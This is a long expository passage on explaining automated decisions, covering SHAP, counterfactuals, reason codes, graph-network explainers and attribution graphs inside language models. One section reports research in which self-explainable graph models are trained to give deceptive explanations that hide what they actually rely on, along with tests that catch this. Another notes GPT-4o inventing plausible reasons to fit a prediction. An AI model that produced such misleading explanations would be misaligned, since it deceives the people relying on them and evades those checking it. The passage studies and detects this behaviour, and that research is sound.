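4. Draw the dotted lines along the highest and lowest of these curves.

If the model only adds, all the curves coincide. At the second lender, clearing a missed payment lowers the score by 0.417 for everyone. At the first lender, it lowers the output by 1 for three of the four possible files with a missed payment and by 0 for the fourth, which is the applicant's, so the dotted lines would be far apart. The card would show her that she shouldn't rely on the attribution, but not that the effect is zero in her own case.

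Two theorems support the card. The first uses the completeness of SHAP to show that if no SHAP value changes by more than a small amount within the group, the output can't change by more than the sum of those amounts. This makes the explanation informative because it rules out models whose output varies more than that within the group. The second theorem limits the effect of interactions between inputs. If each of the $d$ inputs has a SHAP value whose variance among patients with the same value of that input is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then a model that adds up a separate function of each input can match the real one within the group with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$.

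In practice, the guarantees are weaker than they sound. With ten inputs and a variance of 0.01, the second theorem only guarantees a mean squared error below 1, which is of little use for a score of 0.565. The dotted lines come from the patient and 50 neighbours, so another patient within the same ranges could fall outside them. A group of men aged 29 to 62 is also too broad to match any patient closely.

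Nobody has yet tested the cards on people. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work and admit that the SHAP card is rather technical. A doctor who misreads an ordinary SHAP plot might also misread one with dotted lines, or skip the note underneath.

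## Adding what would have changed the decision

An applicant who only wants the loan needs to know what would have to change for the model to approve her, not see a plot of SHAP values. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people this information as a *counterfactual explanation*, such as "with another 5,000 dollars of income, you would have got the loan". The lender can find such statements by running the model on altered versions of her application, so it doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

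### The nearest approved file

Many altered files would lead to an approval, but most of them would ask too much of the applicant. Researchers therefore usually look for the *nearest* one, the approved file that differs least from hers. According to Barocas and colleagues, most of them measure the difference as

$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

Here $x$ is the actual file and $x'$ is the altered one. The term $\text{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation of input $j$, which measures how much that input typically varies among the people in the training data. Dividing by it puts income and years of employment on a common scale.

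With three yes-or-no inputs, it is enough to count the changes. The first lender's model would still deny the applicant after any single change. It would approve her after two changes if her only remaining mark were low savings or a missing credit history, so she has to clear the missed payment and fix one of the other two marks.

Knowing which input to change may not be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a model that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it chooses the cinema. It would choose the beach on a hot day, but still the cinema on a mild one, so "a different temperature" doesn't guarantee a different outing. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can find, for every case, one or more inputs that would change the decision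 whatever their new values were. Each input in the loan model has only two possible values, so the problem doesn't arise there, but advice about income or debt has to include a figure.

### Facts that are absent

The applicant's sister got the loan despite having low savings. A display that highlighted only the marks on her file would show just the low savings, the one thing that counted against her. The model approved her because two other marks were absent. It would have denied her if she had also had a missed payment or no credit history.

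*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that looks for the smallest part of the input that is enough to justify a classification, and the smallest set of things that must stay absent, which it calls *pertinent negatives*. In an image of a handwritten digit, these can be blank pixels. An open-topped 4 is a 4 partly because it lacks the line that would close it into a 9. The paper also applies the method to procurement fraud records and brain activity measurements.

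Facts that an explanation leaves out also matter to people following its advice. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that tells an applicant to raise her income and reduce her debt, but doesn't mention that she should stay in her job. She might raise her income by taking a better-paid job, and the model could then deny her because she has only just started it.

### A true reason and a second denial

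Organisations increasingly use language models to explain denials, and these models can make the same mistake as the lender. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. A family is ineligible if it has net assets above 100,000 dollars or owns a home that is suitable to live in, and both apply to this family. The model Gemma-4-12B was given the rules and the application, but it gave only the assets as the reason, citing the right regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

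Arunkumar V calls the missing property *recourse validity*. An explanation has it if some change to the inputs it cites would reverse the decision while everything else stays the same. Inputs that describe what the person is asking for don't count, because a student who applies for a different grant still hasn't got the one they wanted. Let $\Delta$ be the cited inputs without those, let $x$ be the actual case and let $D$ be the decision rule. The explanation is valid if

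$$\exists y:\quad y_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \notin \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad D(y) = \text{allow}$$

This happens exactly when $\Delta$ contains at least one input from every independent reason for the denial, meaning every minimal sufficient set once the inputs describing the request are set aside. If $\Delta$ misses one of these sets, that set is unchanged and still guarantees a denial; otherwise, some new values for the cited inputs will lead to an approval. The loan applicant's sets are $\{M\}$ and $\{L, N\}$, so "missed payment" fails and "missed payment and low savings" passes. The second explanation passes although it is incomplete, because it needs only one input from each set.

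To find out how often a single reason fails, Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into small programs and checked every possible case. Two of them control access to shared documents and code, two control which software containers may run, and three decide who gets US food assistance, student aid or public housing. In six of the seven, when a denial had two or more independent reasons, there was no single reason that would have been enough in 95% to 100% of cases. The exception was the policy for code, where the reasons all share an input about the person's role. (These figures count every possible case equally, so they are not the rates among real applicants.)

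Twenty language models then explained denials from these systems, and Arunkumar V scored 141,750 of their explanations. The table gives the range across models for denials with several reasons, first with an ordinary request for an explanation and then with an added sentence asking for every rule that caused the denial.

| Models | Valid by default | Valid when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|
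| 11 open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% | 55–91% |
| 4 open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% | 84–98% |
| 5 frontier models (Claude and GPT) | 92–99% | 96–99% |

When a denial had several reasons, checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal which explanations would fail. Across all 20 models, the check ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one 49% of the time in these cases, which is about chance. When a denial had one reason, it did so 93% of the time for the small open models. Of the explanations that gave at least one reason completely and correctly, 37% would have left the person denied.

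Language models used as judges had the same problem when asked whether the reasons were true. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5. Asking whether changing the named facts would get the request allowed worked much better. On that question, GPT-6 Luna ranked valid explanations above invalid ones 97% of the time, though the weakest judge did so only 67% of the time.

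Surprisingly, telling three small models to state exactly what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Asking for every rule improved all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. But the explanations also got longer, with the small models averaging 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and more of the facts were irrelevant. When a denial had four or more independent reasons, the small models still gave valid explanations only 43% of the time.

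Recourse validity is also a lenient measure. An explanation counts as valid if some new values for the cited inputs would change the decision, even if the explanation doesn't give those values, so a list of every changeable input always passes. Arunkumar V therefore had a program make the specific changes that the three small models proposed, and the rules then allowed the request in only 17% to 21% of cases. A lender would do better to compute the reasons from its own decision rule and have the language model put them into words. When the three models were given every reason this way, an average of 95% of their explanations were valid.

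### Do reason codes help?

Lenders often use *reason codes*, short lists of the inputs that counted most in a denial. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether changing the listed inputs would help. Their score for an input is the share of possible changes to it that lead to an approval when other inputs change only as a result. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always work, so having a guarantor scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

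At the first lender, all three of our applicant's inputs score 0. At the second lender, her missed payment scores 1, although her Shapley values are the same at both lenders.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four inputs for each person denied. For a simple linear model trained on home equity loan data, 77.3% of the lists from SHAP and 92.7% of those from LIME contained no input that would get the person approved if changed alone. This is partly because only 41.0% of those denied had such an input, while 36.8% had to change at least two together and 22.2% had no way to get approved. SHAP's lists therefore included such an input for about 55% of the people who had one, and LIME's for about 18%. SHAP's lists did better on the largest dataset, where 46.8% contained no such input.

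The test is too strict in one respect, since people can change several listed inputs together. A letter listing all three of our applicant's marks would fail the test, even though it would contain everything she has to fix. Cheon and colleagues propose listing only inputs that would change the decision on their own, so she would get an empty list. They suggest a warning for people like her, who have to change several inputs at once. For people who can't get approved at all, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or regulators. But someone who can't change the decision may still want to check the file for mistakes.

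Even a useful input can mislead if the lender doesn't give the amount or direction of the change. One person in the data was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. For another, with a monthly income of 4,100, a change in income would lead to approval only if it was a decrease of at least 581.

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, view reason codes more favourably. They had people act as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a weighted sum of the stars decided the application. The counsellors could choose up to four courses for a student to take before reapplying, each worth one star. They saw a counterfactual, an example of a successful set of stars, for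 some students and reason codes, which ranked the three most important skills, for others.

In the first experiment, with 100 participants, 78.5% of the new applications succeeded with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, not a significant difference. The students were also short of money and needed the internship soon, but the explanations didn't account for when each course ran. When the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters but another combination took only two, the successful plans took 2.90 semesters on average with counterfactuals and 2.47 with reason codes. Most participants had simply followed the counterfactual. Even so, 74% said they preferred counterfactuals.

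In a later experiment, showing two counterfactuals side by side raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes. But when both recommended plans were slow, participants again took longer than with reason codes.

These results don't contradict those of Cheon and colleagues. Arunkumar V describes the internship rejections as having a single reason, a total score that was too low. Every extra star brought a student closer to acceptance, and stars in one skill could make up for a shortage in another. The reason codes also named three of the four skills. Our applicant's situation is different because no amount of savings makes up for a missed payment. Reason codes work well when the listed inputs all add to one score, but they can fail badly when a denial has several independent grounds.

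### What the advice takes for granted

The participants in the internship experiment had to allow for a timetable that the model did not account for. Real applicants face many complications like this. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that lenders easily overlook when they give such advice.

Telling people what would have changed a decision assumes that a change in an input corresponds to something they can do. An applicant who needs a higher income could change jobs, but then her length of employment, which may also be an input, drops to zero. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment goes up too, so a smaller raise might be enough.

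Lenders also assume that they can compare changes to different inputs by how much each input varies in their data. A year in the job might be equivalent to 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's data and 10,000 dollars in another's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures which change is easier for her.

A third assumption is that following the advice affects nothing else in the person's life. Someone planning to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to keep his current job because a lender told him to lengthen his employment.

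Finally, the advice assumes that the model stays the same, keeps rewarding changes in the same direction and only answers yes or no. Lenders retrain their models, for example after a recession, so a change that would have worked in spring may not work in autumn. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. As for direction, Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would favour a lower income, but the model Cheon and colleagues trained did so for some applicants, though it was a research model and a bank might have caught the problem before using it. An applicant who wants a low-interest loan may also follow the advice and qualify only for a high-interest one.

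### Who decides what to disclose

To fix these problems and give advice that suits the applicant, the lender would have to know whether she is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to college. It might look for this information on social media. Barocas and colleagues call this an *autonomy paradox*, because the lender would invade her privacy and decide what is best for her in order to help her make her own choices.

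Any partial explanation also gives the lender power, since the lender decides which part to disclose. It could choose a counterfactual that leads to its most profitable interest rate. In our example, the two nearest approved files are equally close, so the lender can tell the applicant either to save more or to build a credit history. If it also sells credit cards, it has a reason to prefer the credit history. A search for the easiest change can also hide discrimination, because it is unlikely to select race, which nobody can easily change. Barocas and colleagues want lenders at least to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty a lawyer has to a client.

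The lender could give up some of this power by showing several counterfactuals or letting people try out changes, but each answer reveals more of the model. Suppose the lender tells our applicant that she can get the loan by clearing the missed payment plus either of her other two marks, and that no other change to one or two marks would work. If she also knows that a mark never helps, she can reconstruct the whole rule. Reconstructing a model with sixty inputs would take far more answers, but the lender still has reason to worry about competitors copying it and applicants gaming it.

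Arunkumar V thinks how many reasons to give depends on the decision. Someone trying to break into a computer system could use a full list of reasons to probe its defences. But an applicant for food assistance who hears only one of three reasons for a denial may fix that problem, reapply and lose months of benefits. That applicant should get every reason, or at least learn that there are others.

### Contesting the decision

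The advice so far helps the applicant adapt to a decision presumed correct, but she may want to show that it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a single counterfactual is poorly suited to this. Advice should concern things a person can change, whereas evidence of discrimination often concerns things they can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual is therefore unlikely to provide both.

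Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To contest the rejections, he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. It might also be true that a PhD would have helped, but knowing that would have been no use to him. An employer that tests for discrimination by race and gender separately can miss a model that would have accepted the applicant only as a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

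Other mistakes are harder to spot. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

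A counterfactual reveals a clerical error largely by luck. In the version of the loan example where the lender has mixed up the applicant's records, the only real mark against her is the missing credit history. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with no missed payment and higher savings, she will see that both are already true. If it picks the other nearest file, which has no missed payment and a credit history, she will find only one of the two mistakes. Huang and Grote point out that it would be easier to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

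For other errors, they propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. This takes some of the choice away from the employer and lets people use what they know about their own lives. The limit protects the model and other people's data, but it also makes people more likely to run out of questions before finding the error.

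People may not know what to ask, either. Behm knew about his disorder but might not have connected it with the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving people case workers who know the model, the law and earlier disputes and can help them choose their questions. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and could conflict with business secrecy, and do not settle how much cost is acceptable.

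## When the explanation is a set of nodes

A lender's model might use both the applicant's own file and data about people who share an address or a bank account with her. The inputs then form a *graph*, with people as nodes and the links between them as edges, and an explanation can include particular people as well as particular facts.

An explanation of a language model can also be a graph, but its nodes are steps in the model's own computation. Although the two kinds of graph look alike, they leave out quite different things.

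### Message passing and GNNExplainer

A *graph neural network* stores a description of each node as a list of numbers and revises it layer by layer. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer into three steps:

1. For each pair of linked nodes, the model computes a message from their current descriptions and the type of link.
2. For each node, it combines the messages from the neighbours, for example by adding or averaging them.
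3. It computes the node's new description from the old one and the combined message.

After one layer, a node's description depends on its neighbours, and after two layers, it also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A two-layer model making a prediction about one person therefore can't use anything more than two links away from that person.

GNNExplainer starts with everything within reach of the node and looks for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that maximises

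$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

$Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the model is trained, so the method searches for the subgraph that makes the model's prediction most certain. It also limits the subgraph's size.

Suppose a lender's model sets an applicant's chance of default to the share of her linked borrowers who have defaulted. She has three links, to two borrowers who defaulted and one who repaid. If the model sees only some of them, its output changes:

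| Links kept | Chance of default | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| One defaulter and the one who repaid | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both defaulters | 1 | 0 |
| One defaulter | 1 | 0 |
| Only the one who repaid | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows score equally well under the formula, even though the borrower who repaid is evidence *against* a default. Ying and colleagues also give a version that maximises the probability of the predicted label, which rules out the last row. A penalty on size then favours the explanation with one defaulter over the one with two. The applicant would see a single name and would not learn that another linked borrower had defaulted, that a third had repaid, or that the model takes an average.

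A real graph has too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent and drops the edges with low weights. It chooses node features in a similar way, blending the hidden ones with random values from the data, as Hide&Seek does. The derivation assumes convexity, a mathematical property that neural networks don't have, so GNNExplainer isn't guaranteed to find the best subgraph, but Ying and colleagues found that it often worked well in practice. It was up to 43% more accurate than the alternatives at finding patterns planted in artificial graphs.

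### What a subgraph can't show

The applicant's missing neighbours are an example of a general problem. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the reason for a prediction may be a property of the graph that no small part of it shows. A shop's model might recommend an item because it is trending. The relevant fact is then how many links the item has, and a picture of five buyers doesn't show whether there were five in total or five thousand.

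Their other example is a street that is congested because it is the only connection between two parts of a city. A map of the surrounding streets can't show that there is no other way across. Both examples are arguments, not experiments, but the problem seems easy to fix by printing the number of links or the street's role next to the picture.

A set of nodes also doesn't show the absence of a pattern, an omission that Longa and colleagues studied experimentally. They tested 12 explanation methods on eight types of graph model, using six datasets where they knew what determined the label. In one dataset, graphs of the first class contained either a grid or a house-shaped pattern, and graphs of the second class contained both. The models tended to learn what marked one class and predict the other by default. For the second class, explanations that matched the planted patterns also tended to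 match the model's behaviour. For the first class, explanations that did well on one of these measures mostly did badly on the other. Longa and colleagues conclude that explanations of a default class are useless and potentially misleading.

Showing that something is absent can require a large explanation. In another dataset, 50 of 1,000 nodes were infected, and each node's label depended on how many steps away the nearest infected node was. A short explanation can show that an infected node is nearby. To justify the label "more than two steps", however, an explanation has to include every path of up to two steps leading to the node, since any of them could have started at an infected one.

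Even the obviously right nodes may not be enough. In a third dataset, each random graph had between one and four star-shaped patterns attached, and the models had to classify it as having one star, two stars, or three or four. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained models only the stars, which a person would point to as the explanation, every model predicted "three or four", even for a single star. These models add up the descriptions of all the nodes, so removing the rest of the graph changes the total, which may be why they failed.

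### Seven nodes and a story

A subgraph can also lose the connections between the nodes it shows. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) applied GNNExplainer to a model that predicts whether a basketball player earns more than the median NBA salary. The graph links 400 players by their interactions on Twitter and includes statistics such as height and games played. Cedro and Martens limited each picture to seven players, citing the psychologist George Miller's 1956 theory that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once.

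In the explanation for player 379, two of the players shown had no path to him. They were important to the prediction, but the players who connected them to him were left out. Connecting everyone took at least 14 nodes, and Cedro and Martens concede that the larger explanation is harder to read. The limit of seven nodes came from research on memory, so there was no reason to expect it to fit the model.

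To address this, they have GPT-4o write a short explanation in plain language from the subgraph, the importance scores and the data on the players. GPT-4o also receives the player's total number of links, which could make up for one of the omissions above, though the published examples don't give that number.

Cedro and Martens asked 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to rate the picture with importance scores, the story, and the two together on eight statements, using a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw examples from the basketball model and from a model that predicts film ratings. The story scored higher than the picture for being understandable (4.3 against 3.3), satisfying (3.8 against 3.0), convincing (3.8 against 3.2) and suitable for communicating predictions to others (3.8 against 2.8). The differences in trust, insight, confidence and future use were not statistically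 significant. The two together scored higher than the picture alone on all eight statements, and 19 of the 20 participants called the stories a useful addition.

Experts rated the stories, but nobody checked whether the stories helped them predict or correct the model. The published stories give some reason to worry, because they contradict each other about whether small forwards are well paid. GNNExplainer's scores run from 0 to 1 and don't show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, but GPT-4o was prompted to suggest why each input pushed in a particular direction, and to use outside knowledge. The story for player 57, whose predicted salary was high, says that small forwards often command higher salaries. The story for player 379, whose predicted salary was low, says that small forwards are less often highly paid. A second story about player 379, based on the 14-node picture,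 says the position is common among the highly paid.

Each story is convincing by itself, so an applicant, who would see only one, could not tell that GPT-4o had made up the reason to fit the prediction.

### The smallest explanation can score zero

Other researchers build the explanation into the model. In a *self-explainable* graph network, an *extractor* picks a subgraph and a *classifier* makes the prediction from it. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that, under idealised conditions, common ways of training such models favour the smallest subgraph that gives the right label when it is the classifier's only input.

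That subgraph can have a faithfulness score of zero. Take a model that answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and give it a triangle. The smallest explanation is any one of the three edges. Let $p$ be the probability that changing the rest of the graph changes the answer, and let $q$ be the probability that changing the explanation does. The scores are

$$\text{Suf} = e^{-p}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-q}$$

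and faithfulness is their harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either score is. With one edge kept, nothing done to the others changes the answer, so $p = 0$ and Suf is 1. But with that edge removed, the other two still give a "yes", so $q = 0$ and Nec is 0. Faithfulness is therefore zero as well. The loan applicant's "missed payment" did badly on comprehensiveness for the same reason.

The zero seems harsh, because one edge is enough for this model. A more serious problem is that different models can have the same smallest explanations. Suppose a second model outputs "yes" only if *every* node has an edge. It also outputs "yes" for the triangle, and for a single edge with its two endpoints, so its smallest explanations are the same three edges. Azzolin and colleagues proved that these two models have the same smallest explanations on every graph where they agree, so collecting more such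 examples wouldn't help an engineer distinguish them. Minimal sufficient sets do differ between the models. For the triangle, such a set has one edge under the first rule and two under the second, because if only one edge were guaranteed, the third node might have none.

When a label depends only on whether some pattern is present, as it may in chemistry, the smallest explanation of a positive answer is also a minimal sufficient set, so the problem does not arise.

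Perfect faithfulness isn't the right goal either. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary graph networks that never give two different inputs the same internal description. For these networks, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within reach of the node, or the whole graph if the prediction is about the whole graph. That explanation is the same whatever the model learned in training, so it reveals nothing about what the model learned. The lender's averaging model has a similar problem. Removing any of the applicant's three links changes her predicted chance of default, so only the full list is strictly faithful.

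Testers have to rely on approximate scores, which depend on how they change the graph. In one comparison of three models on unfamiliar graphs, which model had the best sufficiency score depended on how the researchers altered the graphs, though the margins were small. Some common necessity scores also fail to penalise explanations padded with less important edges. On one of them, explanations containing the top 30% of edges scored 18 and those containing the top 90% scored 21. On a version that always deletes the same number of edges, they scored 54 and 34. A lender that quotes a faithfulness score should therefore disclose how it computed the score.

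A self-explainable model allows one further check, which is to run it on its own explanation. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, show that it may then choose different edges, because each node now receives different messages. On a dataset with planted patterns, the edges whose scores changed were mostly unimportant ones. Tai and colleagues use this to clean up explanations. If an edge has a score of $m$ and the score changes by $\Delta$ on the second run, they replace it with

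$$\max(0,\ (1 - \eta\Delta)\,m)$$

where $\eta$ sets how heavily to penalise unstable edges. The correction needs no retraining and adds only about 4–6% to the computation.

They also found that pushing one model harder to give short explanations, by selecting fewer edges, reduced its accuracy from at least 95% to 81% and made the scores of even the important edges unstable.

### Explanations unrelated to the reasoning

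The extractor in a self-explainable model sees the whole graph, so its choice of subgraph can encode the answer.

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with graphs of red and blue nodes. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which don't affect the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then show the green node for label 0 and the violet node for label 1. The classifier only has to learn which colour stands for which label. The model is right every time, and its explanations never include a red or blue node.

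Azzolin and colleagues proved that for five published types of self-explainable model, this solution is as good as any other under the models' own training objective. They then trained three types of model to give such explanations on four datasets: the coloured graphs, handwritten digits converted to graphs, molecules, and sentences from film reviews. The planted explanations included background pixels for the digits and punctuation for the reviews. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models' explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score (a measure of overlap) of at least 92%. Accuracy stayed close to that of normally trained models, and on the digits it was sometimes higher. A provider could use the same technique to hide a model's reliance on a protected characteristic.

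Faithfulness tests can miss an explanation that leaves out the nodes the model uses. For example, a model might compare the number of red and blue nodes and predict label 0 when they tie. It also predicts label 0 for a graph with three red nodes, two blue, one green and one violet, and the explanation is the green node. Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction, because the model only counts nodes. Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes, which is a tie, so the prediction is still 0 and the explanation passes both tests.

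The new score that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), keeps the explanation and tries adding back different parts of the rest. For an explanation $R$ of a graph $G$,

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\bigl(f(G), f(G')\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the whole model and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In the example, adding back the violet node and the two blue ones flips the label to 1, which exposes the explanation. There are 32 ways to keep or drop the five red and blue nodes, and six of them leave more blue than red. Larger graphs have far too many combinations to try, so in practice EST tests a sample.

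The table shows how many of the planted explanations each test rejected, as a range across the three types of model. Each test could alter a graph 50 times. Rejecting more is better, because all of the planted explanations were designed to be unfaithful.

| Data | Delete the rest | Delete random edges from the rest | Swap in the rest of another graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12–32% | 0–11% | 0–3% | 48–49% |
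| Digits | 65–93% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21–70% | 70–75% | 99% | 94–97% |
| Film reviews | 8–51% | 4–14% | 7–14% | 49–62% |

The older tests mostly worked on the digits, but each missed most of the planted explanations on at least two of the other datasets or for some of the models. EST was the most consistent, although it also missed about half of the planted explanations on the coloured graphs. Allowing more alterations raised its rejection rate to about 65%.

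The same failure occurred when Azzolin and colleagues trained the models normally, without sabotage, using settings that encouraged short explanations. On the coloured graphs, all three types of model were at least 98% accurate, yet EST rejected between 59% and 87% of their explanations. One model classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels, and EST rejected almost all of its explanations. EST rejected only 2% of the explanations from another model, which highlighted the digit itself. A user could not tell from the accuracy figures which kind of model they had.

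An explanation can pass EST without being useful. On the film reviews, EST rejected none of one model's explanations because the model highlighted the entire sentence. EST can also reject an honest explanation if the model behaves oddly on an unfamiliar graph. Azzolin and colleagues accept such false alarms because they consider it worse to let a deceptive explanation through.

### Nodes inside a language model

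A language model's input is a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words). Highlighting the influential tokens leaves out all the steps between them and the answer. *Attribution graphs* are meant to show those steps. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced them in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, using an 18-layer language model.

Each layer of such a model has two main parts. *Attention* moves information from one token's position to another's, and a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, processes the information at each position. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to many unrelated things, so a list of influential neurons would tell a reader very little. The method therefore works on a substitute:

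1. Train a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLPs. It uses *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record where its attention goes. Hold these attention patterns fixed, along with the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its numbers.
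3. Wherever the imitation differs from the original MLPs, add an *error node* to make up the difference.
4. Compute the effect of every node on every later one.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effects between features linear, which simplifies the last step. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the connection from $s$ to $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$. The effects on a node can be added up, whereas in the loan example the effect of one mark depended on the others.

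The full graph is far too large to read, with thousands of nodes even for a short prompt. To prune it, the researchers convert the effects arriving at each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring whether an effect is positive or negative. If $A$ is the table of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node along all routes is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose one feature supplies 80% of the effect on the answer, and "Texas" supplies half of the effect on that feature. "Texas" then has an influence of 0.4 on the answer through that feature. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes. It typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

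### From Dallas to Austin

One of Anthropic's published graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers grouped similar features by hand and labelled the groups. The features for "Dallas" activate a group for "Texas". The word "capital" activates a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Together, these two groups activate a group that promotes the answer "Austin". There is also a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

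Highlighting "Dallas" and "capital" in the prompt would have identified the right words, but a model that had only memorised "Dallas, capital, Austin" would produce the same highlights. The graph shows an intermediate step, "Texas", that appears nowhere in the prompt and can be tested. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model used the "Texas" step and that the step wasn't just a product of the substitute model.

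### What the attribution graph leaves out

Anthropic is open about the gaps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as revealing the model's steps only "partially".

The largest gap comes from holding the attention patterns fixed. Suppose a story introduces "Doctor Ruiz" and later reaches the word "Doctor" again. The model predicts "Ruiz" by attending to the word that followed "Doctor" the first time. The graph shows information flowing from "Ruiz" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word, which is most of what a reader would want to know.

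Error nodes are another gap. They affect later nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from, so part of the answer has no traceable cause, even though pruning can hide a small error node.

The graph also leaves out features that are off. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for making these graphs, computes effects only for features with nonzero activation, error nodes and input tokens. But a feature may be off because another one suppressed it, and the answer may depend on its being off, just as the sister's loan depended on marks she didn't have. According to the reading notes in Knowledge Atlas, suppression is generally hard to read from these graphs, and only about a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying insight. Published graphs like the one for Dallas are therefore probably clearer than a typical one.

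Researchers have since filled in some of what was missing. In July 2025 a group at Anthropic extended the method to attention. The score that decides how much one position attends to another is a product of two descriptions, one for each position. If features with activations $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ make up the first description, and features with activations $b_j$ and directions $v_j$ make up the second, the score is

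$$\Bigl(\sum_i a_i u_i\Bigr)^{\!\top} W \Bigl(\sum_j b_j v_j\Bigr) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

where $W$ contains the model's learned weights. Each term on the right belongs to one pair of features, so the largest terms show why the model looked where it did. In the story, the top pair might be "this word is Doctor" and "the word before this was Doctor". This makes the explanation longer, because every important connection through attention now needs an explanation of its own, and the error terms remain.

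Teams from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have also replicated and extended the graphs. In an introduction to that work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare understanding an AI model to biology, since in both cases researchers are trying to explain mechanisms that nobody designed. The open-source tool suits this approach because anyone with a supported open model can set a feature to a new value and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

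Another approach is to build a model that needs less pruning. Researchers have trained language models in which most connections have a weight of zero, so that the parts responsible for a behaviour form a much smaller and more readable circuit. But these models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, so the method doesn't yet explain the models that people use.

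## Testing the explanation on people

A lender can on its own check any of these displays against its model. To find out whether applicants can use one, it has to give people the display and a task to do with it.

Asking people whether they like an explanation is not enough. Law students trusted a bail model once its explanation left out race, even though the model used race. People planning courses for would-be interns preferred counterfactuals even when these led to slower plans.

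### A test for the loan letter

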